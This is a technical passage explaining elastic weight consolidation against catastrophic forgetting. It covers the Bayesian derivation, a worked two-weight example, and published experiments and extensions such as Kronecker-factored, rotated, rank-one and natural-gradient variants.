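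The method did much worse in a harder version of Permuted MNIST, where the network also had to work out which task an image came from. It reached 29.64% accuracy, against 48.25% for the empirical Fisher and 46.73% without a penalty. The method could also be used on published models whose training data are unavailable, but developers seldom release the optimiser's stored averages with the weights.

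### Importance that vanishes after convergence

Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, ran into the shrinking estimates when they trained a network to forecast how lithium-ion cells lose capacity. The network learned from three manufacturing batches of cells in turn, with EWC protecting what it had learned from the earlier ones. They first computed importance from squared mini-batch gradients after training had converged, and the values were near zero. The penalty was about $10^{-4}$ of the loss on the data and had no effect. They concluded that one must compute the Fisher before convergence, and did so at the tenth of about twenty passes through each manufacturing batch's data.

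The formulas above suggest a different explanation, because the Fisher itself does not vanish at convergence for a network trained on squared error. When Lim and See trained the network on all cells together, its typical error was about 0.01. Squared errors of that size make the empirical Fisher about 10,000 times smaller than the Fisher, and squaring the average gradient of 32 examples can make the estimate up to 32 times smaller again. To estimate the Fisher itself, one can add Gaussian noise to each prediction, treat the result as the label and square the gradient for that example alone. The importance from the tenth pass is instead too large, because it includes the squared slope of a loss that is still falling. It also describes different weights from those at which the penalty is centred.

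With the earlier importance, the mean error on test cells was 0.021, 3.3 times the error after training on all cells together. Lim and See explain that there is no forgetting for EWC to prevent when successive batches come from the same distribution. But their network did forget some of what it had learned, since the error on cells from the first manufacturing batch rose from 0.004 to 0.013 as it learned the other two. They kept λ fixed at 0.4 and report no sequential run without the penalty, so their results do not show how much the penalty helped.

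## Elastic weight consolidation with two tasks

When a network is trained on a new task, EWC adds a term to the loss that pulls each weight towards its value at the end of the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled it on synaptic consolidation in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. In experiments that selectively erased this growth, the mice lost the skill. EWC similarly makes some weights harder to move than others, by amounts derived from a Bayesian argument.

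### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about the weights by a probability distribution. The prior $p(\theta)$ applies before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with a dataset to give the posterior. Suppose task A has a dataset $\mathcal D_A$ of $N_A$ examples and task B has a dataset $\mathcal D_B$ of $N_B$ examples. Applying the rule to A and then to B gives

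$$p(\theta|\mathcal D_A,\mathcal D_B)=\frac{p(\theta|\mathcal D_A)\;p(\mathcal D_B|\theta)}{p(\mathcal D_B|\mathcal D_A)}.$$

This step is exact if the two datasets are independent given the weights. The posterior from task A serves as the prior for task B. It contains everything that A's data imply about the weights, so a learner that could store the whole distribution would lose nothing by discarding the data.

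The denominator does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no effect on training. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote it as $p(\mathcal D_B)$. The datasets are independent only when the weights are known. Similarly, two flips of a coin with unknown bias are not independent, because heads on the first makes heads on the second more likely.

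Now take logarithms. Since $\log p(\mathcal D_B|\theta)=-N_BL_B(\theta)$, finding the most probable weights means minimising

$$N_B\,L_B(\theta)-\log p(\theta|\mathcal D_A).$$

The first term is ordinary training on B. The second equals $N_AL_A(\theta)-\log p(\theta)$ plus a constant, so computing it exactly requires A's data.

The Laplace approximation removes this requirement. Let $\theta_A^*$ be the weights at which training on A reached the peak of the posterior. The gradient of $-\log p(\theta|\mathcal D_A)$ is zero there, so its second-order expansion has no linear term. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with precision $\tau$ for every weight, the expansion is

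$$-\log p(\theta|\mathcal D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top\left(N_AH_A+\tau I\right)(\theta-\theta_A^*)+\text{constant}.$$

This step is approximate unless the old loss is quadratic. Huszár notes that, under some regularity conditions, the approximation becomes exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow. Those conditions normally include an invertible curvature matrix, which a network with exactly flat directions does not have.

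The next step replaces $H_A$ with $F_A$, so the curvature becomes $N_AF_A+\tau I$. This replacement is exact where the residual term is zero and approximate elsewhere. Huszár justifies it by assuming near-perfect predictions on task A, and uses the empirical Fisher. As the earlier sections showed, neither that assumption nor the empirical Fisher is safe for cross-entropy.

The full matrix $F_A$ is too large to store, so EWC keeps only its diagonal entries $F_{A,i}$. This is another approximation, and it treats the weights as independent under the posterior. The objective for task B is now

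$$N_B\,L_B(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\left(N_AF_{A,i}+\tau\right)\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues drop the prior's precision $\tau$ and replace the sample size with a tuned number. Dividing by $N_B$, so that the first term is the usual average loss, gives the EWC loss:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_{A,i}\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

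Replacing the sample size with a tuned λ is a practical choice that does not follow from Bayes' rule, which would set λ to $N_A/N_B$. That ratio is 1 for two tasks of equal size and 100 if the old task has a hundred times more data. Huszár explains the tuned value as a correction for finite data. A posterior that is too narrow makes the penalty too stiff, so this correction would put λ below $N_A/N_B$, but researchers often report values in the hundreds or thousands. Estimators that make $F$ too small probably explain part of the difference.

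Without $\tau$, the penalty barely constrains weights whose Fisher entry is near zero. Keeping $\tau$ adds the same small amount to every weight's penalty coefficient. The penalty is centred on $\theta_A^*$ rather than zero because $\theta_A^*$ already reflects the prior's pull towards zero.

### The algorithm

The first part of the procedure runs once, at the end of task A, and the second is ordinary training with one added line. The version below computes the exact Fisher diagonal on $m$ inputs from A, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

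```
At the end of task A:
    anchor = copy of the weights
    F = 0 for every weight
    for each of m inputs x from task A:
        for each possible label y:
            g = gradient of log p(y|x)
            F = F + p(y|x) * g^2 / m
    discard the data of task A

For each batch of task B:
    g = gradient of the average loss on the batch
    g = g + lambda * F * (weights - anchor)
    weights = weights - eta * g
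```

All products and squares are entry by entry. During training on B, the computer stores three numbers for each weight: its current value, its anchor and its importance. In Bayesian terms, the anchor is the mean of the Gaussian that summarises task A, and the importance is the Gaussian's precision up to the factor λ. A large importance therefore means A's data leave little uncertainty about the weight.

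A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 400 units has 478,410 weights. Its anchor and importances take about 3.8 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the 60,000 training images take 47 megabytes. Storing the anchor and importances no longer saves memory when the network is large and the dataset is small. A network with 28 million weights needs 224 megabytes for them, while 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels take 154 megabytes.

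### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and task A left them at $(1,1)$, with importances 10 and 0.1. The loss on task B is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-4)^2$, which is zero wherever the weights add up to 4. With $\lambda=1$, EWC minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-4)^2+\tfrac12\left[10(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1(\theta_2-1)^2\right].$$

Write $u=\theta_1-1$ and $v=\theta_2-1$ for the two displacements. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

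$$(u+v-2)+10u=0,\qquad(u+v-2)+0.1v=0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $v=100u$, so the second weight moves 100 times as far as the first, in inverse proportion to their importances. Substituting back gives $111u=2$, so $u=0.018$ and $v=1.80$.

The table compares this result with the results of training with no penalty and with a uniform penalty of the same total stiffness, 5.05 on each weight. The comparison assumes that the old loss is exactly the quadratic with curvatures 10 and 0.1.

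| Penalty | Final weights | Rise in old loss | New loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | (1.02, 2.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Uniform, 5.05 per weight | (1.28, 1.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| None | (2.00, 2.00) | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves both weights equally, because the new loss has the same slope in each. A uniform penalty shortens the move but does not change its direction. The best uniform strength, 5.05, brings the sum of the two losses to 1.43. EWC achieves a lower sum by moving mainly the weight that the old task hardly uses. It gives the same weights as training on both tasks together, because the old loss in this example is exactly a diagonal quadratic.

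The penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero at the anchor. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights go from 1 to 1.20. On the second step, the penalty's gradient is 2 for the first weight and 0.02 for the second, while the new task's loss has a gradient of −1.6 for both. The first weight falls to 1.16 and the second rises to 1.36.

Raising λ to 10 limits the rise in the old loss to 0.05 but leaves the new loss at 0.50. Lowering λ to 0.1 lets the old loss rise by 0.19 and brings the new loss almost to zero. So even a weak penalty protects the old task well in this example, if training runs long enough. The weights first move close to the line where they add up to 4, and the penalty then moves them slowly along it towards the point where the old loss is lowest. If training stops before this movement ends, a weak penalty protects the old task less than the formula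 predicts.

### The penalty as a price on changed predictions

Chaudhry and colleagues derive the same formula from the divergence $D$ between the old and new predictions on the old inputs, but λ has a different meaning in their derivation. They minimize $L_B(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta)$, so λ weights changed predictions relative to the new loss, while in the Bayesian derivation it is a ratio of sample sizes. With $\lambda=1$, EWC allows a divergence of 0.1 on the old inputs if that lowers the new loss by more than 0.1. In the worked example the penalty ends at 0.16. A two-class model would have that much divergence if its probability for one answer fell from 0.9 to about 0.65 on every old input. It would still give the same answer on most of those inputs, so a network can have a noticeable penalty without losing much accuracy.

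### Forerunners

Fifteen years before EWC appeared in a journal, French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, described a method that also replaces the old loss with a quadratic around the old weights. They feed random inputs through the trained network and treat its outputs as the correct answers. The prediction errors are then exactly zero, so the residual term vanishes and the Hessian of the squared error needs only first derivatives:

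$$H_{ij}=\sum_{p}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial f_c(x_p)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f_c(x_p)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where $p$ runs over the random inputs and $c$ over the outputs. This is the Fisher for squared error with unit noise variance, summed over random inputs. The method needs no stored data at all, but it measures how sensitive the network is on noise, which may differ from its sensitivity on the old task. French and Chater name the choice of random inputs as one of three things that determine the quality of the approximation, along with the shape of the old loss and the distance from the old weights.

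The experiments used very small networks. In the first, a network with 8 inputs and 32 hidden units learned four patterns and then four others chosen to interfere with them. The method used 100 random inputs and gave the old quadratic a weight of 8. Averaged over 100 runs, the error on the first four patterns was 0.38, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, and the network got 67.5% of them right, compared with 10.25%. In the second experiment, a network learned the party membership of 20 members of the US Congress from their votes, one member at a time. The method reduced the average error by only 0.05, but relearning a forgotten member took 16.9 passes instead of 30.8.

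French and Chater stored the full matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. They suggested a diagonal version for larger networks but left testing its performance to future work. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also cite ELLA, a 2013 algorithm by Eaton and Ruvolo that uses a quadratic penalty. It has to invert matrices with as many rows as the model has parameters, so it has mainly been used for linear and logistic regression.

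*Laplace Propagation* (Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan, 2003) is also a predecessor of EWC, on the Bayesian side. Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan write a posterior as a product of factors, such as one for each chunk of data, and approximate each factor by a Gaussian. To update one factor, they maximise the product of that exact factor and the current approximations of all the others, then take a new Laplace approximation of the factor at the maximising point. They repeat this for every factor until the approximations stop changing, and prove that any point where the procedure stops is a local optimum of the true posterior.

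With two tasks, EWC is the first pass of this procedure. It approximates task A's factor at $\theta_A^*$, then trains on B with that approximation. A second pass would return to A's data and expand A's loss around the new weights, correcting errors caused by the weights moving away from $\theta_A^*$. EWC cannot make a second pass once A's data are gone, so the proof does not cover EWC.

### The original experiments

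Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on Permuted MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 ReLUs on three tasks in turn, each a different shuffle of the pixels, with 20 passes through the data per task. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task dropped as soon as training on the second began and kept falling. A uniform penalty on all weights reduced forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept its performance on the old ones. The three methods ranked in the same order as in the worked example.

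They then extended the sequence to ten tasks and compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and which earlier researchers had used against forgetting. They tuned both with 50 random combinations of settings. The dropout baseline also used early stopping on validation images from every task seen so far, which gave it access to old data that a continual learner would not normally have. Dropout's average performance still fell as tasks accumulated, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

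Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether two tasks shared weights by scaling the tasks' Fisher matrices to the same trace and measuring their overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap was high in every layer when the tasks differed only in a central square of 8 by 8 pixels. When the square was 26 by 26 pixels, the overlap was low in the early layers and high near the output, where both tasks use the same ten labels.

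Permuted MNIST probably favours this kind of penalty. The pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them have almost no gradient and almost no importance. A new permutation moves the pen strokes onto some of these pixels, whose weights the penalty leaves almost free to change.

The journal version of the paper adds a test that shows a drawback of the method. A linear network with 1,000 weights learned to match random patterns to random yes-or-no answers, one after another. With plain gradient descent, the signal for the first pattern faded slowly until the number of patterns approached 1,000, and then exponentially. With EWC, it kept fading slowly, and the network retained more patterns near its capacity. Far beyond capacity, EWC retained fewer patterns than plain gradient descent, because the importances grow with every pattern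 and slow learning until the network has trouble learning anything new.

In the most demanding test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the future score each possible action will bring, on Atari games. They drew ten games at random from 19 that a separate DQN could play at human level within 50 million frames, and presented them in random order, with returns to earlier games. The penalty for each game used $\lambda=400$, a value found by search, and applied only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of that game. At each switch between games, they recomputed the Fisher from 100 small batches of recent play.

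The agent had other help besides the penalty. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard DQN, and every layer had a few parameters specific to each game. A separate module identified the game on the screen, because the choice of EWC penalties depends on the game, and the agent kept a store of recent experience for each game it recognised.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above, so the highest possible total was 10. Averaged over ten sets of games with four runs each, the total without EWC stayed below 1, so the agent never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned to play several. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the total only modestly, so errors in recognising the game were not the main obstacle. The total still fell short of that of ten separate DQNs. Based partly on a test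 in which they added noise to the weights, the researchers suspect that the Fisher underestimates the importance of some weights.

### The 2025 replication

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They used the same network size and added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, to improve performance. It is unclear from the original paper whether its network used batch normalisation. Besides Permuted MNIST, they tested Rotated MNIST, where each task turns the digits by a different angle.

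On three tasks, EWC forgot less than plain training or a uniform penalty, especially on the first task, but sometimes learned the later tasks slightly less well. The gap was smaller over ten tasks with ten passes through the data for each. On Permuted MNIST, EWC was clearly more accurate only on the first task, and its average accuracy over all tasks was similar to that of plain training. On ten rotations from 0° to 90°, EWC was better on the first task and overall.

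The original early-stopping rule ends training on a task when the error on all tasks seen so far rises for more than five checks in a row. In the replication, Loke and colleagues found that it stopped training on most tasks after about two passes because the network was forgetting earlier tasks, not because it was overfitting. Such a rule can hide forgetting by cutting short the training that causes it.

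The best λ in their cross-validation was 1,000, and they used 10,000 or 20,000 for the final three-task figures. Larger values sometimes made training diverge because the penalty alone multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by $1-\eta\lambda F_i$ at each step, so the distance grows whenever $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=10{,}000$, this happens to any weight whose importance $F_i$ is above 0.2.

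The accuracy did not fully match the original results. Loke and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning, architecture or computing power explain the gap, and raise the possibility of undisclosed training tricks. Batch normalisation may be another cause. Its running averages of each layer's inputs shift to match the newest task's data, and EWC does not protect them because they are not learned by gradient descent.

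The comparison between methods in the three-task experiment is also flawed, because plain training and the uniform penalty used a momentum of 0.6 while EWC used none. Momentum of 0.6 makes the effective step about 2.5 times longer at the same learning rate, and longer steps on a new task tend to cause more forgetting. Some of EWC's advantage in that experiment may therefore come from its shorter steps.

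## Errors from the diagonal and from distance, and richer penalties

EWC stores one curvature value per weight, measured at the anchor. This causes a correlation error, because the penalty ignores interactions between weights, and a distance error, because the curvature of the old loss changes as the weights move away from the anchor. Storing more of the Fisher reduces the correlation error, but the distance error affects any quadratic penalty, even one built on the exact Hessian.

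### Two errors in a two-weight network

For the network $f=abx$ from earlier, with its original targets of 0.5 and 1.5 and its anchor at $a=b=1$, the old loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ plus a constant, and every entry of $F$ is 1. If the weights move by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, the full Fisher gives the penalty $\tfrac12(\delta_a+\delta_b)^2$. Its diagonal gives $\tfrac12(\delta_a^2+\delta_b^2)$, which leaves out the interaction term $\delta_a\delta_b$.

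| New weights | Rise in old loss | Full Fisher | Diagonal | Correlation error (diagonal minus full) | Distance error (full minus true rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 | −0.00005 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | +0.500 | +0.125 |
| (2, 2) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

For small moves, nearly all the error comes from ignoring the correlation. The diagonal penalizes raising both weights, which harms the old task, as much as raising one and lowering the other, which hardly affects it. Tuning λ cannot fix this, because doubling it corrects the first row but doubles the error in the second.

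The error from ignoring correlations between weights can grow with the number of weights. If $d$ weights have the same effect on the output and all move by the same amount, the diagonal penalty is $d$ times too small. If each weight instead changes randomly and independently, the interactions cancel on average and the diagonal is correct to second order. But gradient descent moves weights together, because the same errors on the new task drive all of them.

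The move to (2, 0.5) shows the distance error most clearly. The network computes exactly the same function as before, but the full Fisher gives a penalty of 0.125, because the equally good weights lie on a curve and the quadratic penalty approximates that curve by a straight line. The Fisher's diagonal entries at (2, 0.5) are 0.25 and 4, while the stored values are both 1, so the first stored importance is four times too large and the second is a quarter of what it should be.

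### Adding noise to the weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher diagonal by training agents on single Atari games and adding random noise to their weights. They compared three kinds of noise as its size increased:

- Uniform noise has the same variance for every weight.
- Inverse-Fisher noise has a variance of one over the weight's Fisher entry plus a small constant, so it mostly changes weights that EWC would let move.
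- Null-space noise changes only weights to which the network's output should be entirely insensitive, according to the Fisher.

In every game, agents tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise, so the diagonal carries useful information about which weights matter. Null-space noise, which should have had no effect, hurt the score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did in every game, so some weights with no measured importance were important.

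Ignored correlations are an unlikely cause, because the diagonal is correct on average for independent noise. And if a weight's diagonal entry is exactly zero, its interactions with all other weights are zero too, because $F_{ij}^2\le F_{ii}F_{jj}$. Distance may be a cause, since a ReLU unit that is off in every sampled situation gives its incoming weights a zero gradient, but noise can switch it on. Sampling may be another, since a limited sample of play could miss rare situations that affect the score. An exact zero can also come from the degenerate minima described earlier, where second derivatives do not determine the effect of larger moves.

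Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant" and that their method underestimates parameter uncertainty. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) describes a similar problem as overestimating uncertainty. The two papers use "uncertainty" differently. Giving a weight too little importance makes its distribution too wide in the Gaussian that summarises the old task, which overstates the uncertainty about the weight's value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues seem to mean uncertainty about whether the weight matters.

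### The Fisher of one layer

Within one layer, the Fisher has a structure that makes a good approximation affordable. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one example, the score with respect to the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ is $g_ix_j$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the unit's summed input. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is therefore an average of four factors, which one can approximate by a product of two averages:

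$$\mathbb E[g_ig_k\,x_jx_l]\approx\mathbb E[g_ig_k]\;\mathbb E[x_jx_l].$$

The right-hand side is the Kronecker factorisation used in K-FAC, and it needs only two small matrices, $P=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ for the units and $Q=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ for the inputs. The factorisation is exact for a single example, and for a whole dataset if $gg^\top$ and $xx^\top$ are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, even the diagonal entries can be wrong. For example, if a single weight has $x^2=1$ and $g^2=3$ on one example and $x^2=3$ and $g^2=1$ on another, the true Fisher entry is 3 and the factorised one is 4.

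The table shows how much memory each way of storing the curvature needs for a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units, at four bytes per number. It leaves out the anchor and the biases.

| Stored curvature | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 78,400 | 0.3 MB |
| Rank-one | 78,400 | 0.3 MB |
| Kronecker factors | 624,656 | 2.5 MB |
| Diagonal after rotation, with the rotations | 703,056 | 2.8 MB |
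| Full matrix for the layer | 6.1 billion | 25 GB |

The Kronecker factors take eight times as much memory as the diagonal here because the layer has many more inputs than units. They would take twice as much in a layer with equal numbers of both. Both kinds of penalty also need less memory when training changes only small additions to a frozen pretrained model, as in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) and *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

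### Rotating the weights

A diagonal penalty works well if the weights do not interact, so Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, change the coordinates of each layer to reduce the interactions. Their procedure, rotated EWC, has four steps.

1. After training on the old task, compute $P$ and $Q$ for each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix and use them as the columns of two rotation matrices, $U_P$ and $U_Q$.
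3. Replace the layer's weights $W$ with $W'=U_P^\top WU_Q$, and place fixed layers before and after that apply $U_Q^\top$ and $U_P$. The network computes the same function as before, since $U_PW'U_Q^\top=W$.
4. Train $W'$ on the new task with ordinary EWC.

The rotated inputs are uncorrelated, and so are the rotated gradients, so the Fisher of $W'$ would be diagonal if the Kronecker factorisation were exact. (The formula in the paper rotates the inputs by the transpose of the matrix used here, which would not generally make them uncorrelated.) In a small digit classifier, the diagonal held 40.8% of the energy of one layer's Fisher before the rotation and 74.4% after.

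Liu and colleagues split each of four image datasets into two tasks and did not tell the network which task an image came from. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the first and second task after training on both.

| Dataset | EWC | Rotated EWC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.8 / 92.8 | 91.6 / 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.5 / 51.5 | 30.2 / 54.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 42.3 / 48.6 | 53.3 / 45.2 |
| Stanford-40 (actions) | 44.3 / 58.4 | 52.3 / 52.6 |

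On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the rotation improved accuracy on both tasks. On the other two datasets, it improved accuracy on the first task at the expense of the second. A larger λ could also do this, but the rotation also raised average accuracy by two to three points. The gain was larger with four tasks. On the action images, average accuracy after the last task was 37.2% with the rotation and 23.0% without it. In the MNIST experiments, rotating only the convolutional layers did not help.

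### Kronecker factors in the penalty

Ritter and colleagues put the Kronecker factors directly into the penalty. Let $M=W-W^*$ be a layer's displacement from its anchor. The penalty for the layer is

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\left(M^\top P\,M\,Q\right),$$

which takes two matrix products with $M$ and never forms the full matrix. If $P$ and $Q$ are diagonal, this becomes a penalty on individual weights. Their off-diagonal entries add the interactions that EWC leaves out.

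They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 versions of Permuted MNIST in a row, which was more tasks and a smaller network than in earlier work. With Kronecker factors, average accuracy over the 50 tasks stayed above 90%, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data seen so far. The diagonal penalty did clearly worse, and no λ gave it a good balance between accuracy on the first task and on the latest.

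Ritter and colleagues multiply a Fisher summed over the training examples by $\lambda$, so Bayes' rule gives $\lambda=1$, and a best value far from 1 is a sign of a poor approximation. At $\lambda=1$ the network learned new tasks well but slowly forgot the first, and at 100 it remembered the first perfectly but could not learn new tasks well. The best value for the Kronecker penalty was 3. Ritter and colleagues infer that the approximate posterior is still somewhat too wide, the opposite of the bias Huszár expected from the Laplace approximation.

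On a harder sequence of five image datasets, from handwritten digits to small colour photographs, average accuracy was 83.0% with the diagonal penalty and 85.3% with the Kronecker-factored one. Almost all of the gain came from the last two datasets. Accuracy on street-view house numbers rose from 79.8% to 85.8%, and on the photographs from 53.3% to 58.8%. The diagonal penalty already preserved accuracy on the three earlier datasets well, so the better curvature estimate mainly helped the network learn new datasets.

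Neither rotation nor Kronecker factors would help the two-weight network, because both methods treat layers as independent and its weights belong to different layers. Both would give the same penalties as the plain diagonal. This limitation may matter in language models, where Granziol and Juarev found strong interactions between layers.

### A rank-one penalty for diffusion models

A low-rank matrix can include interactions between layers, because each of its directions spans all the weights. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, argue that a single direction is enough for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by predicting the noise added to training images.

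At high noise levels the input is almost pure noise, so the best prediction is roughly the input multiplied by a constant. Wang and colleagues assume that the network then acts as a linear map $A$ on its input $x$, while the ideal output is $\gamma x$ for some number $\gamma$. Up to a constant, the gradient for one example is

$$(A-\gamma I)\,xx^\top.$$

Replacing $xx^\top$ with $\|x\|^2$ times the identity matrix makes every example's gradient a multiple of $A-\gamma I$. If all gradients point the same way, the empirical Fisher has only one direction with nonzero curvature, that of the mean gradient.

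The replacement is wrong for any input with more than one component. If $A-\gamma I$ is a multiple of the identity and the input has 1,024 pixels, the cosine similarity between one example's gradient and $A-\gamma I$ is only $1/\sqrt{1024}\approx0.03$. However, Wang and colleagues measured gradients that were mostly close to parallel. They trained a diffusion model small enough to compute its full empirical Fisher, which they estimated from 1,024 samples at each of nine noise levels. At one high noise level, the second eigenvalue was just 2.2% of the first. The gradients are probably close to parallel because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so each image's gradient is already an average over many positions.

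They found that the diagonal had a relative error near 1.0 at every noise level, the same as a matrix of zeros would have. This is expected for a nearly rank-one matrix whose direction is spread over many weights, because the off-diagonal entries make up almost all of the sum of squares.

With $\mu$ for the mean gradient and $g$ for one example's gradient, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\left(\mu^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\right)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb E[(\mu^\top g)^2]}{\|\mu\|^4}.$$

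The quantity $\mu^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$ is the first-order change in the average old loss, so the penalty holds that average near its old value and does not restrict movement orthogonal to $\mu$. At an exact minimum $\mu$ is zero and gives no direction, so the method relies on the gradient that remains when training stops. It also approximates the empirical Fisher, which need not resemble the Hessian. The method needs little memory, because the single number $\mu^\top\theta^*$ can be stored in place of $\theta^*$.

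Wang and colleagues combined the penalty with distillation, in which the old model generates images and the new model learns to match the old model's predictions on them. The table shows the FID at the end of training, averaged over all tasks. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, and lower is better. CIFAR-10 has five tasks, and the reduced-size ImageNet has twenty.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
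|---|---|---|
| No penalty or distillation | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal penalty only | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-one penalty only | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Distillation only | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation and rank-one penalty | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Training on all classes together | 23.3 | 11.7 |

The rank-one penalty clearly improved on distillation alone, while the diagonal penalty made the images worse. On CIFAR-10, neither penalty helped without distillation. The comparison between the two penalties is less certain, because all the methods used $\lambda=15{,}000$ and the best $\lambda$ can differ by orders of magnitude between curvature estimates. Penalties of rank two to five did no better than rank one. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating the extra directions with limited computing power.

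### Measuring the curvature again

One way to reduce the distance error is to expand the old loss again at the new weights. Ritter and colleagues did this to check whether old curvature estimates lose information as the weights move. After each task, they recomputed the curvature of every earlier task at the latest weights, which requires the old data.

Recomputing the curvature made no significant difference on the 50 permuted tasks. On the five image datasets, average accuracy was 85.35% with recomputed Kronecker factors and 85.40% with the stored ones. This may be because the penalty keeps the weights close to where the stored curvature was accurate. The test recomputed the curvature only between tasks, so it cannot show what happens if the weights move far during a task and then return.

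De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026). Citing a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, they argue that stored curvature becomes increasingly misaligned with the true curvature of earlier tasks. They also cite a 2025 method by Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme that updates a low-rank estimate of the curvature during learning, but without old data such updates can only reflect the current task.

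### Using the curvature to shape the path

Even a perfect penalty can allow forgetting during training. In the earlier EWC example with importances 10 and 0.1, with $\lambda=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the old loss rises by about 1.7 in eight steps before the penalty slowly reduces the increase to 0.19. If the old loss were not quadratic, the penalty might not bring the weights back.

Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, address this by using the old curvature in the update as well as in the loss. At each step they look for the best move within a region whose size they measure by the old task's curvature, so that steps can be long in flat directions and must be short in steep ones. Let $\Lambda$ be the curvature matrix in the penalty, including its strength, and let $L_B$ be the new loss on the matching scale. The update is

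$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla L_B(\theta)+(\theta-\theta^*)\right].$$

This is the gradient of the penalised loss multiplied by $\Lambda^{-1}$. The multiplication changes the path but not where the gradient is zero, so the method has the same possible end points as EWC with the same curvature. In the example, with small enough steps, the weights move in a straight line to the final point. The second weight always moves 100 times as far as the first, and the rise in the old loss never exceeds 0.19.

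Kao and colleagues show the same effect with two quadratic losses. When they made the new loss non-convex, gradient descent on the exact penalty reached a local minimum where the old task was forgotten, while their method reached one where it was not. Without the term $\theta-\theta^*$, their method's update resembles those of projection methods, which steer training away from directions that matter to old tasks. With projection methods, the parameters can still drift to the new task's minimum if training runs long enough.

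In their experiments they approximated $\Lambda$ with Kronecker factors. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent after the last task. In the columns marked "unknown", all tasks share one set of outputs and the network is not given the task an image belongs to.

| Method | Split MNIST, task known | Split MNIST, unknown | Split CIFAR-100, task known | Split CIFAR-100, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
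| No penalty | 81.6 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 18.4 |
| EWC, diagonal | 98.7 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 20.0 |
| EWC, Kronecker factors | 99.0 | 67.9 | 76.6 | 26.6 |
| Natural continual learning | 99.6 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 38.8 |
| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.7 | 78.8 | 46.9 |

In every column, changing the path improved results more than replacing the diagonal with Kronecker factors did. When the task was known, the diagonal was already within four points of training on all tasks together, so a better curvature estimate could help only a little.

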